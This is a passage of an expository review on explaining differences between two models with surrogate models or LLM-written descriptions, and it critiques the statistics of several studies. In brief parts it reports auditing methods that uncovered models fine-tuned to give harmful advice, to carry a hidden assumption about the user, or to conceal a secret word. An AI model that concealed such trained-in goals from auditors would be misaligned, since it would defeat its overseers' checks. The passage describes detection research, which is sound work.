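| Dataset | Model type | Differing cases | Matching cases | Overall |
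|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Blood | Decision tree | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Blood | Neural network | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Diabetes | Decision tree | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Diabetes | Neural network | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Car | Logistic regression | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Car | Decision tree | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
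| Car | Neural network | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The Diabetes trees did better than their overall score suggests. Their three figures are consistent only if the models disagreed on about a third of the test cases, in which case copying would have scored about 0.67. The Car descriptions did worse than copying for all four verbalizers, all three model types and all three levels of disagreement, taking the middle of each band as the disagreement rate. Doda and colleagues correctly describe the Car results as well above random guessing, but that is an easy standard to beat because guessing among four grades is right only a quarter of the time.

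Each pair of models had fewer than 20 differing test cases at this level, so the accuracy on those cases is imprecise. The evaluator also always received a description, so its accuracy without one is unknown. A language model that knows something about diabetes might predict some of the disagreements from just a patient's glucose level and the first model's answer.

### What the descriptions contain

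A good description can state a general tendency that would take many rules to express. For two decision trees on the Car data, Claude wrote that the second model was more lenient and tended to assign higher grades. GPT-4o and Gemini also described it as more generous. A buyer can learn from this what to expect from the second model without reading its thresholds.

The details are less reliable. Claude and GPT-4o located the leniency mainly among cars with low maintenance costs, while Gemini located it among cars with high ones. For a pair of logistic regressions on the Blood data, Claude and GPT-4o picked out nearly the same region of inputs, but Claude wrote that the first model predicts a donation there and the second doesn't, while GPT-4o wrote the reverse. An evaluator that predicts a difference whenever a case falls in the region could score well with either description, so the test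 may not catch this kind of mistake. It would be a serious mistake for the bank, which needs to know which model rejects people.

The ranges can also be meaningless to a reader. The Blood descriptions give values from about −90 to −60 for the number of months since the last donation. Doda and colleagues had rescaled the data, but their prompt still gave the unit as months. Converting the values back to months before writing the descriptions would fix this.

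Asking for ranges creates another difficulty. Suppose A approves applicants when income + job is above 0, and B approves them when income + 2 × job is above 0. If job is −1, the models disagree about incomes between 1 and 2. If job is −2, they disagree about incomes between 2 and 4. The disputed applicants lie in a wedge whose limits on income depend on job, so no single pair of ranges can describe them. The verbalizer has to either cover only part of the wedge or include many applicants on whom the models agree.

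### Adding the models' structure

In another experiment, Doda and colleagues gave the verbalizer a text version of each model as well as the sample: the weights of a logistic regression or neural network, or the splits of a tree. The trees' structure helped a great deal. These are GPT-4o's results for trees at the middle level of disagreement:

| Dataset | Differing, without and with structure | Matching, without and with structure | Overall, without and with structure |
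|---|---|---|---|
| Blood | 0.63, 0.73 | 0.81, 0.92 | 0.77, 0.88 |
| Diabetes | 0.54, 0.77 | 0.95, 0.98 | 0.82, 0.91 |
| Car | 0.52, 0.70 | 0.79, 0.89 | 0.73, 0.85 |

On the Blood data, at a disagreement rate of 22.5%, about 73% of the predicted differences would be real. Using the description would remove a little under half of the copy baseline's errors, a far larger gain than for the logistic regressions above.

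Providing the weights made little difference to the results for logistic regressions and neural networks. This is surprising for logistic regression, because the two models' weights and constants determine every prediction, and therefore every disagreement. But the evaluator sees only the description, and a weighted sum is hard to express in a paragraph about ranges. A tree already consists of conditions on ranges, so a language model loses much less when turning it into prose.

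A bank that has both trees could also find their exact differences by overlaying the leaves. The language model would then be useful mainly for condensing a long list of regions into a summary people will read.

Doda and colleagues also compared models trained on different data. They flipped the sign of a quarter of one feature's values in the Blood data and trained the second model on the result. For logistic regressions, accuracy on differing cases was between 0.67 and 0.96, depending on the verbalizer. But GPT-4o's overall accuracy (0.70) is lower than its accuracy on both differing cases (0.82) and matching cases (0.75). Overall accuracy is an average of the two and should lie between them, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.

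### Searching for disagreements

VERBA depends on whatever disagreements its sample contains. If two models disagree on 2% of applicants, a sample of 150 will contain about three disputed cases, too few to show a pattern. Malladi, Menon and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning*, solve this with SLED, a method that invents inputs on which the models disagree.

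The search starts from a random input $s$ and repeatedly makes small changes to its features to reduce

$$L(s) = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_1(s), f_2(s)\big) + \beta\,d(O,s), \qquad \mathrm{CE}(f_1,f_2) = -\sum_y f_1(y)\ln f_2(y),$$

where $f_1(y)$ and $f_2(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to class $y$. The cross-entropy, CE, is large when the second model considers the first model's preferred class unlikely. With $\alpha = -1$, reducing $L$ pushes the models apart, and with $\alpha = 1$, it brings them together. At each step, the gradient, which is the rate at which $L$ changes with each feature, determines how to change the input.

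The second term keeps the input realistic. Without it, the search might return a 150-year-old applicant with a negative income, because models often behave erratically far from their training data. $O$ is a set of ten real reference inputs, and $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance from them, which accounts for how much the features vary and how they vary together. If an input's distance exceeds the average for the reference inputs by more than one standard deviation, $\beta$ is 10 and the search mainly reduces that distance. Otherwise $\beta$ is 0.05 and the search is guided mainly by the models' predictions. Ten inputs are only a rough guide to realism, especially for the wine data in the experiments, which has eleven features.

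Malladi and colleagues collect 30 inputs on which the models differ and 30 on which they agree. GPT-4o then writes a paragraph that begins "The models diverge when" and goes on to describe when they converge. SLED needs very little training data, but it needs gradients, so it doesn't work on decision trees or random forests, and an outsider who can only query a model can't use it.

Text classifiers need an extra stage because a gradient cannot change a sentence gradually. The search instead changes the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A linear map converts embeddings from one classifier to the other. For each final embedding, Malladi and colleagues take the closest match from a collection of sentences written by a language model. Their published algorithm does not check that the classifiers still disagree about that sentence, so some examples may be mislabelled.

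### Results on balanced tests

Malladi and colleagues test whether GPT-4o can use a description to predict if the classifiers will agree about an input. Unlike VERBA's evaluator, it sees neither classifier's output. They call its accuracy on the invented inputs used to write the description "faithfulness", and its accuracy on new, real inputs "simulatability". Half of the real test inputs are disagreements, so always predicting agreement scores 50%. These are the averages over ten tasks with tabular data:

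| Source of the explanation | Faithfulness | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|
| SLED | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| MaNtLE-PF | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| MaNtLE | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Anchors | 0.28 | 0.31 |

SLED's simulatability ranged from 0.61 on the wine data to 0.79 on measurements of rice grains. Without the distance penalty, average simulatability fell to about 0.52, so descriptions of unrealistic inputs were almost useless for understanding real ones. The choice of language model mattered much less, with scores between 0.71 and 0.74 when GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1 wrote the descriptions instead of GPT-4o. Newer models have superseded all of these too.

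SLED averaged 0.67 on three text tasks, including hate speech detection, while a language model with access to the classifiers' full training data but not to SLED's examples averaged 0.57.

A balanced test is harder to pass by copying, but it makes false alarms look less common than they would be in practice. Suppose a reader of a SLED description correctly identifies 72% of disagreements and 72% of agreements. The models disagree about 200 of the bank's 1,000 applicants. The reader would flag 144 of those 200 and 224 of the other 800, so only 39% of the flags would be correct. The reader's overall accuracy would be 72%, compared with 80% for assuming the models always agree. On a balanced test, the VERBA result for logistic regressions on the Blood data would be about 0.74, the average of 0.64 and 0.83. That is close to SLED's average, though VERBA's evaluator had the advantage of seeing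 one model's output.

On the wine data, faithfulness was 0.97, but simulatability was only 0.61. In one description, the models diverge when volatile acidity is between 0.08 and 0.554 and converge when it is between 0.0845 and 0.5809. The ranges for citric acid and pH overlap almost as much. The language model appears to have given the limits of the two sets of examples without finding what separated them. By contrast, a reader can immediately apply a description for the banknote data, in which the models agree only when the variance and entropy features are both negative.

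Ten people, all studying for or holding computer science degrees, also tried to predict agreement from SLED's descriptions and were right 63.5% of the time. On average, they rated the descriptions 4.61 out of 5 for informativeness and their own confidence in classifying new cases 3.87 out of 5. No comparison group used another kind of explanation, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done better or worse with a list of rules.

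### Why one baseline does worse than guessing

On a balanced test, an explanation with no information should score about 50%, the same as giving one fixed answer every time. Anchors scored 31%, so reversing every prediction made from its explanations would have given 69% accuracy, not far below SLED's.

The baselines were designed for other tasks. MaNtLE describes one classifier in words, so Malladi and colleagues joined its descriptions of the two classifiers. LIME and Anchors explain single predictions. LIME uses a linear formula that holds near one input, and Anchors uses a rule that is meant to be right almost every time it applies. To adapt these two methods, Malladi and colleagues trained a difference model and used them to explain its predictions. A poor difference model would account for scores near 50%, but not for a score of 31%.

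Malladi and colleagues don't explain the low score. An Anchors rule may cover only some inputs, and GPT-4o may have given no usable answer for the others, which then counted as errors. Or the labels for agreement and disagreement may have been swapped in some runs. That would fit the results for bank marketing data, where Anchors averaged 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.43. A spread that large is only possible if many runs were almost entirely right and many others almost entirely wrong. The problem may not be limited to Anchors, because the plain language-model baseline scored only 0.38 on one of the text tasks.

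SLED's lead over Anchors is therefore weaker evidence that its descriptions are good than its scores well above 50%. Malladi and colleagues did not test joint surrogate trees or a tree fitted directly to the disagreements, which would have been the most informative comparisons for tabular data.

### When the models write text

Two chatbots will rarely give word-for-word identical answers, so their disagreement rate means little. It is more useful to look for differences that recur, and researchers call this search model diffing. The Alignment Forum post *building and evaluating model diffing agents* compares it to understanding a large computer program through a series of small changes, which programmers call diffs.

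Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, use a method that needs only the models' answers:

1. **Extract.** Give both models the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two answers.
2. **Cluster.** Replace the models' names with a neutral label, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference, and group similar differences together.
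3. **Summarize.** A language model turns each group into one testable statement. The statement is attributed to whichever model accounts for most of the differences in the group, and the group is dropped if that share is below 65%.
4. **Test.** For 500 new prompts, another language model acts as judge. It reads the statement and both answers without knowing which model the statement is about, and decides which answer fits better or that neither does.

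Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge chooses one of the answers. Accuracy is the share of those choices that match the statement, so a coin toss would score 50%. Earlier work combined the two in a single score,

$$\text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1),$$

which has the same form as a difference model's gain over copying. Kempf and colleagues prefer to keep them apart. A behaviour that appears in 10% of answers and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every answer but identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

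They tested the method on three pairs of models. In two pairs, one model was a fine-tuned version of the other, meaning it had been trained further on a narrow set of examples. The third pair was two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model that has since been superseded.

| Second model in the pair | Statement about it | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuned on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% |
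| Same | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemma, fine-tuned to assume a female user | Gives detailed but false information | 72.0% | 26.5% |
| Gemini, preview release | Uses tables to organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Same | Uses clear headings and sections | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The statement about harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts, and it was right for all 17. It described the most important difference between the models, which a developer who looked only for common differences would have missed.

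Kempf and colleagues checked the finding about tables by counting them, and found tables in 0.7% of the older Gemini release's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. Nobody had documented this change. The bank could confirm this sort of difference without trusting a language model. Many of the other statements about Gemini were weaker. Their average accuracy was 63.4%, compared with more than 87% for statements about the two fine-tuned pairs.

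For comparison, they tested a method based on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. This method runs both sets of answers through a third model and looks for features that are active more often for one set. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency but described differences at different levels. The sparse autoencoder method described the change in tables as more frequent use of the vertical bar and hyphen, the characters used to draw them. This description is easier to check automatically than "uses tables" but harder to understand.

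### The hidden assumption that the method missed

Neither method found that the fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its user was a woman. Both found side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and sometimes repetitive answers.

Kempf and colleagues first confirmed that the assumption of a female user appeared when they asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. They then found that only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it. Even on those, both the original and the fine-tuned model assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A search of almost 20,000 WildChat prompts produced 513 especially suitable ones, but the two models still showed no clear difference.

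The judge was also inconsistent. It labelled one answer as assuming a female user because of the phrase "especially for women", but labelled another answer with the same phrase neutral. A better judge would not have solved the main problem, because the behaviour hardly appeared in the answers. A surrogate of the bank's models would likewise miss the difference between them if the sample contained none of the applicants they treated differently.

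The tests measure whether a reported difference is real, which is similar to measuring precision. They can't measure recall, because nobody has a complete list of the ways two chatbots differ. Researchers can get some idea of recall by planting a known difference, as in the Gemma experiment, or by choosing prompts that target a particular concern.

### Testing descriptions statistically

A language model can find an apparent pattern in almost any two sets of answers, so some of its descriptions will only reflect chance variation in the sample. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical test to guard against this.

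For each group of prompts on similar topics, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one description of how the two models differ. A second language model, the discriminator, receives the description and a single answer to a new prompt, but isn't told which model wrote the answer. It scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of one model or the other. If the description is useful, the two models' answers should receive different scores.

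A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rankings of two sets of scores, measures how easily such a difference could arise by chance. Because Pope and colleagues test many descriptions at once, they also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes each test stricter so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the accepted descriptions should be false discoveries. They measure the size of a difference by AUC, which is 0.5 if the discriminator ranks the two models' answers no better than chance.

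To see whether the method could recover a known difference, the researchers instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt a particular personality. They did this for 36 personalities, four times each, and looked for the difference using prompts about the other 35. Nearly every group of prompts produced a description that passed the test. In every run, at least one group's description identified the assigned personality, and on average 65% of the groups' descriptions did.

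The other 35% did not identify the personality but still had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that did. They usually captured a related but less specific trait. A description can therefore pass the test without naming what was changed. It can also pass when only part of it is true. If B's answers are much shorter than A's but equally polite, the description "shorter and less polite" may still let the discriminator tell the models apart. Pope and colleagues accept that not every clause of a validated description need be accurate.

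They then compared three real modified models with their originals. The table shows the average number of descriptions that passed the test and their mean AUC.

| Modification | Prompts about personality | Prompts about people and groups | Prompts about misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 of 135 (0.74) | 25 of 50 (0.70) | 13 of 15 (0.71) |
| Editing ten facts | 41 of 135 (0.63) | 37 of 50 (0.71) | 13 of 15 (0.71) |
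| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 of 135 | 10 of 50 (0.59) | 0.7 of 15 (0.58) |

Editing ten facts in a model had unexpected effects. One of the edits concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the edited model began bringing up Albanian and Soviet politics when asked about other subjects, for example by describing entertainers as political figures. A conventional test that measured only the model's preference for "yes" or "no" found almost no change in its personality.

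The Harry Potter model helped check for false alarms. It produced no accepted descriptions on the personality prompts, so the method does not always report a difference. On prompts about people and groups, it more often left answers incomplete or got facts wrong. That difference was small, with an AUC of 0.59, and a reader who saw one answer from each model would often be unable to tell which was which. As with the missed assumption about gender, the choice of prompts determined what the method could find. Each description cost about $0.09 to produce and test, so the bank could afford to try many sets of prompts.

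### Looking inside the models

Researchers may find a difference in a model's internal activity even if it rarely shows in the model's answers. The Alignment Forum post *narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* reports that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject changes its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), even on the first few words of an unrelated passage. A language-model agent that used these changes identified the purpose of the fine-tuning far more accurately than agents that could only talk to the model. Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data weakened the changes in activations.

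*Diff Mining* (2026) needs less access. It compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, and lists the tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. An agent reads the list, asks the models a few questions and writes a description. In one example, the agent concluded that a model had been trained to advise patients about medication. According to *Diff Mining*, the list reveals the training subject even when the text the models are given is unrelated to it. Kempf and colleagues had less success when they looked for the tokens on which two Gemini releases disagreed most, finding mainly formatting differences, such as different symbols around equations.

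Researchers can also train a model to describe the internal differences between two models directly in words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, aim to describe how fine-tuning has changed a model's weights. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, work with differences in activations instead. One part of a natural language autoencoder turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training rewards both parts for an accurate reconstruction, so the text has to preserve information about the activation.

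To compare two models, Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and turn the result into text. Subtracting activations, like subtracting surrogate coefficients, does not obviously give a meaningful answer, so they tested it with analogies. For example, subtracting the activation for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should produce a text that mentions "queen". Across four models, 80% to 87% of the texts named the expected word when the activations came from the words themselves, and the texts almost never named the subtracted word.

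They then applied the method to models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word for most of them. The models did not have to generate any text, because the most informative activations came before the user's question. They also used the method to detect models whose narrow fine-tuning had made them behave badly more generally. It did better than a baseline that used only the models' answers, but worse than the best existing methods.

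Reported internal differences also need testing, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends treating them as hypotheses until they are confirmed. It warns that methods for finding internal features can wrongly report that a feature exists in only one of two models. Even a feature that is present may have no effect on the model's behaviour.

Subtracting activations or weights also requires two models with the same internal layout, such as an original and its fine-tuned version. If the bank's A is a neural network and B is a random forest, B has no matching activations or weights to subtract, so the bank can compare only the models' predictions.

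## Whether a surrogate and a verbal explanation do the same job

In an appendix to their paper, Doda and colleagues explain why they describe differences in words instead of training a readable model. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A readable model that predicts B's output from the features and A's output aims to replicate predictions.
2. VERBA aims to explain how two models differ.
3. VERBA also involves predicting one model from the other, but only to test a finished description.
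4. A readable model has no linguistic component.
5. It therefore addresses "a different task altogether".

They do grant that a surrogate model can reveal where two models behave alike. This is a large concession, because two outputs either match or differ, so a complete account of where A and B agree also shows where they disagree.

### Imitation as a route to explanation

A surrogate is fitted to imitate predictions, but people who fit one for interpretation also want something they can read. If they only wanted imitation, they could copy the target model and get perfect fidelity. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) describes a linear surrogate that the researchers shortened by selecting variables. They did not use logistic versions for classification, partly because these become hard to interpret when there are many classes. *IDEA* (2026) converts a language model's verbal judgements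 into numbers, then uses a logistic regression to make decisions from them. Replacing the regression with a small neural network raised average accuracy from 66.7% to 67.4%, but the researchers kept the regression because its coefficients show how much each factor contributes.

Surrogate methods such as DeltaXplainer and the joint tree also aim to explain differences. Doda and colleagues' argument therefore applies at most to the one surrogate they considered. It has some merit there, because that surrogate can end up describing B alone instead of the difference. Using A's score as an offset avoids this.

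ContrXT turns differences between rules into sentences. VERBA's descriptions also come close to being rules in prose, because VERBA prompts for numerical ranges. So do some of the SLED descriptions from Malladi and colleagues. According to one, for data on whether a pair of scales will balance, the models diverge when both distances are between 1 and 4, at least one weight is between 1 and 3, and neither side has maximum values. A rule with three conditions would convey this equally well.

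### A description and its reader

The claim that prediction serves only as a test is true of VERBA, but the test makes a description work like a surrogate. With $E$ for the evaluator, $v$ for the description and $s$ for a conditional surrogate with coefficients $\mathbf{b}$, the two predictions of B's output are

$$\hat{y}_B = E(x, y_A; v) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat{y}_B = s(x, y_A; \mathbf{b}).$$

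The surrogate and the verbal explanation are both functions that predict model B's output from an applicant's features and model A's output, though the surrogate's parameters are numbers and the explanation's are words.

In *Verbalized Machine Learning*, Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024) treat a language model with a text prompt as a function of this kind. They fit it like an ordinary model, except that training rewrites the text and the result is a paragraph. One language model uses the current description to make predictions for ten cases. Another compares these predictions with the right answers and revises the description, and the process repeats with the next ten cases. The second model can also change the type of description, for example by replacing a straight line with a curve when the line fits badly.

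VERBA could work the same way if the verbalizer revised its description after seeing the evaluator's mistakes. Prediction would then be part of writing the explanation, and the two methods would no longer differ in this respect. Doda and colleagues suggest iterative prompts as a future improvement.

A trained surrogate can therefore compete with a description on VERBA's own score. Doda and colleagues are right that explaining involves more than reconstructing predictions. A list of B's decisions about every test applicant would let a reader score 100% without understanding anything, and the conditional surrogate $6\,\text{income} - f$ was exactly right but left out the feature that mattered. A description can have the same fault, though. Doda and colleagues also rely mainly on reconstruction scores to show that VERBA's descriptions are informative, so they can't dismiss a surrogate for being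 good at reconstruction.

### What words can express

A stronger argument for verbal explanations is that they can refer to properties that a surrogate's features don't capture. In one of SLED's descriptions, two hate-speech classifiers differ on posts that express frustration, sarcasm or ironic criticism of social problems. A surrogate fitted to word counts could at best find words that often accompany sarcasm.

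A language model can create features that a surrogate is missing. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) introduces statistical models built from statements such as "asks about COVID symptoms". Each statement is true or false of a given text, so it can serve as a yes-or-no feature. *SemTree* (2026) builds decision trees in which each split is a written question, with criteria for answering "yes", "no" or "unknown". *J-Miner* (2026) recovers compact rules from a text classifier's internal signals. The rules still gave the same decision about 88% of the time when run on concepts predicted from the text instead.

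Fitting can also improve the concepts a language model chooses. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), language models compare pairs of items and give reasons for their choices, and a statistical model combines the reasons into a short list of features. This method recovered features significantly better than asking a language model directly, even when that model was GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Asking for a description in one step, as VERBA does, may therefore miss concepts that the same language model could help to find.

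The writer of a verbal explanation can also choose how abstract to make it. Kempf and colleagues had language models rate descriptions of differences between chatbots from 1 (very specific) to 5 (very abstract). The statement about Gemini's use of tables scored 3.0, while the version about vertical bars and hyphens scored 1.33. The researchers warn that some descriptions, such as "produces better responses", are too abstract to help anyone. The bank can make its tree shallower, but that only removes conditions. It doesn't replace "income above $60,000, no missed payments and ten years in the job" with "financially secure". The shorter phrase is easier to remember, but a reader can't tell exactly which applicants it covers.

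### Evidence from lay readers

Most people find prose easier to follow than the output of standard explanation methods. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a study in which general users compared such output with stories a language model wrote from it. They found the stories more convincing than SHAP values alone in 93% of cases, and more convincing than counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would alter the prediction, in 90%. People who read the SHAP-based stories also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better in objective tests.

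Analysts showed a similar preference in practice at a financial institution that looks for "money mule" accounts, which criminals use to move stolen money. According to *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), they found charts of SHAP values slow to interpret. They judged more quickly whether an alert deserved investigation when a language model replaced a coded feature name and a score of +0.34 with a phrase about a sudden spike in money coming in. Non-experts in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning* (2026) also rated stories as more accessible and useful than SHAP plots.

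People's preferences are weak evidence of accuracy. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) notes that research on narrative explanations has often measured how convincing, quick or easy to use they are. In *From XAI to Stories* (2026), the rated quality of explanations for lay readers depended on which language model wrote them, not on whether it had access to feature attributions. A language model that writes well may therefore produce an equally satisfying explanation with less evidence about how the model it is explaining works.

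These studies also compared prose with charts and lists of numbers that explain one model. They did not test whether people understand how two models differ better from a paragraph or a short tree. A tree may compare with prose much more favorably than a SHAP plot does, at least for readers with technical training, given how well the graduate students in Bastani and colleagues' study understood an extracted tree.

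### What fitting a surrogate adds

A surrogate gives the same prediction for an applicant no matter who uses it. Predictions from a verbal description depend on the reader, who may interpret "lower incomes" as below $20,000 or below $40,000. If the reader makes a wrong prediction about an applicant, the bank can't easily tell whether the description was inaccurate or the reader misunderstood it. A computer can apply a surrogate tree exactly, so any error comes from the tree.

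Surrogates are also easier to reproduce. Least squares returns the same coefficients every time the bank fits it to the same applicants. Language models can be much less consistent. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rank the three factors that most influenced their decisions. In a task about recommending financial advisers, a measure of how much the rankings varied between repeated queries was 0.929 when the models named factors in their own words and 0.235 when they had to choose from a fixed list. A bank could restrict a verbalizer in the same way, but the verbalizer could then no longer describe anything outside the feature list.

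The bank can also measure a surrogate's error in detail. In a surrogate tree, as *ReasonX* (2026) explains, each leaf has its own fidelity. The bank could learn, for example, that a rule about young applicants matches model A 98% of the time and a rule about self-employed applicants only 70%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets four requirements for calling a surrogate faithful:

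- Its outputs correlate with the target's at 0.85 or more.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the target's.
- Its agreement with the target, corrected for chance, is at least 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
- It still matches the target after an intervention that preserves only the parts of the target that the surrogate names.

A reader could use a description to make predictions, which could then be tested for accuracy and agreement, but the reader's mistakes would affect the results. Few descriptions are precise enough for the correlation test, which needs a score for every case.

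High fidelity doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compares several kinds of surrogates for the Schelling model, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. The surrogates fell into two groups that ranked the variables differently, and the researchers concluded that most of the surrogates' explanations described the surrogates themselves instead of the simulation.

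### Naming qualities, then fitting a regression

Since words are good for naming differences and fitting is good for measuring them, some researchers do both. Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, use this approach to compare the style of two chatbots' answers:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of paired answers and proposes qualities on which they differ, such as a scale from formal to friendly.
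2. Two other language models judge which answer in each pair has more of each quality. They judge every pair twice, with the order reversed, and a judge whose verdict changes with the order counts the pair as a tie.
3. The method drops qualities on which the judges rarely agree or that hardly separate the chatbots.
4. One logistic regression uses the remaining scores to predict which chatbot wrote which answer. Another predicts which answer users preferred.
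5. GPT-4o looks at the pairs that the first regression got wrong and proposes new qualities.

VERBA lacks the last step, which uses prediction errors to improve the verbal description. Dunlap and colleagues used this step to compare Llama-3-70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all of which newer models have since replaced. The regression identified which model wrote which answer in 68.7% of pairs after one round and 80.3% after three, compared with 72.1% for a ready-made list of ten qualities. Llama's answers were friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics.

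Unlike a list of differences, the regression on preferences shows which differences users seem to care about. Users tended to prefer humorous answers on writing tasks and less humorous ones on science and programming questions. The regression coefficients are only associations, as Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge. An answer may seem more engaging because it is accurate, for example.

The preference predictions were also weaker than they look. On mathematics problems that both GPT-4o and Llama-3-405B had solved, the qualities predicted which model wrote an answer 97.1% of the time and which answer was preferred 72.8% of the time. But GPT-4o's answers won 76% of the comparisons, so always choosing GPT-4o would have predicted preferences better. In a test on news summaries, one model won 71.1% of comparisons, while the regression predicted only 61.4% of them correctly. Like the copy baseline,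 always choosing the more popular model explains nothing, but a regression that can't beat that rule is poor evidence of why the model is more popular.

Dunlap and colleagues also checked the named qualities against a study in which 200 people had compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones. VibeCheck found most of the differences that people had noticed, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes made up facts and that it interpreted questions more literally than people did. The regression can't recover a difference that the language model never proposed. The judges often make mistakes, and rerunning the method can produce different qualities.

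### Fitting a tree, then describing it

For loan applications, the bank could work in the opposite order. It would fit a joint tree to models A and B, then ask a language model to summarize the tree. VERBA did better when it was given the structure of decision trees, which suggests that this could work well. However, those trees were the target models themselves, and a surrogate tree would add its own errors.

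The bank could measure the errors from the tree and the text separately. Suppose the joint tree is wrong about whether the models agree for 10% of applicants, and someone reading the summary gives a different answer from the tree for 5%. The reader is then wrong about the models for at most 15% of applicants. If readers often differ from the tree, the bank can rewrite the summary without refitting the tree, but rewriting won't correct the tree's own errors.

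Automatic checks should test the logic of the rules before a language model describes them. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted faults in sets of rules, and automatic checks found every structural fault. When a set of 64 rules contained one that could never apply, language models noticed it only two or three times in ten. A language model that misses this might describe the rule to the bank as a real difference between A and B.

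### Checking a model's account of itself

If A and B are language models, the bank can also ask each of them how it makes decisions and use a surrogate to check the answers. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested such accounts by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person had random weights for five attributes, such as the ceiling height and natural light of a flat. The models saw examples of choices but not the weights.

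Plunkett and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions to each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had actually learned, and separately asked the model which weights it used. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Versions without the training could not guess the weights; their correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. When the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the imaginary people, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

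A model can also make good decisions but describe them inaccurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models and tested them during training. Early in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters already followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports correlated only weakly with the weights behind its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Two smaller models learned to choose well, but their reports correlated negatively with the weights behind their choices.

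When a regression and a model's own explanation conflict, the regression seems to be the better guide to what drives the model's choices. Freedman and Toni compared the attribute that a language model named as most important with the one that contributed most in a regression fitted to its choices. The two matched 61.0% of the time. In 314 cases where they differed, removing the regression's attribute changed the model's choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the one the model named changed it 36.0% of the time. Disagreement was more common in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes contributed almost equally (42.0%) than in the quarter where one clearly dominated (11.0%).

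Pawar and colleagues checked explanations by changing one factor at a time, without a regression. In 57.6% of the adviser recommendations, at least one factor that the model left out of its explanation had a larger effect on its decision than one of the three it named. The rate was 25.8% when the models judged how risky a prompt was.

Even an accurate account may not come from a model observing its own reasoning. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the model may be retrieving a fact about its preferences that was stored during training. This matters little if the bank only wants a correct description and can check it with a regression, but more if the bank wants to trust the model's account of decisions the bank can't check.

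Comparing two such accounts is harder than checking one. Suppose A actually gives income a weight of 30 and B gives it 40, and each model's reported weight is typically off by 20, with independent errors. The error in the reported difference is typically $\sqrt{20^2 + 20^2} \approx 28$, almost three times the true difference of 10. The bank would do better to compare the regressions and use the models' accounts as suggestions about what to test.

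### An experiment that would compare them directly

No published study appears to have compared trained surrogates and verbal descriptions on the same test. Malladi and colleagues came closest, but they did not report how well the difference model behind their LIME and Anchors explanations predicted disagreements. That would have been the most useful number to compare with SLED's score.

A direct comparison could follow VERBA's design. Every method would learn from the same cases and then predict B's outputs for the same test cases, given the features and A's outputs. The researchers would then swap A and B and average the results.

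| Method | What the reader receives | What its score would show |
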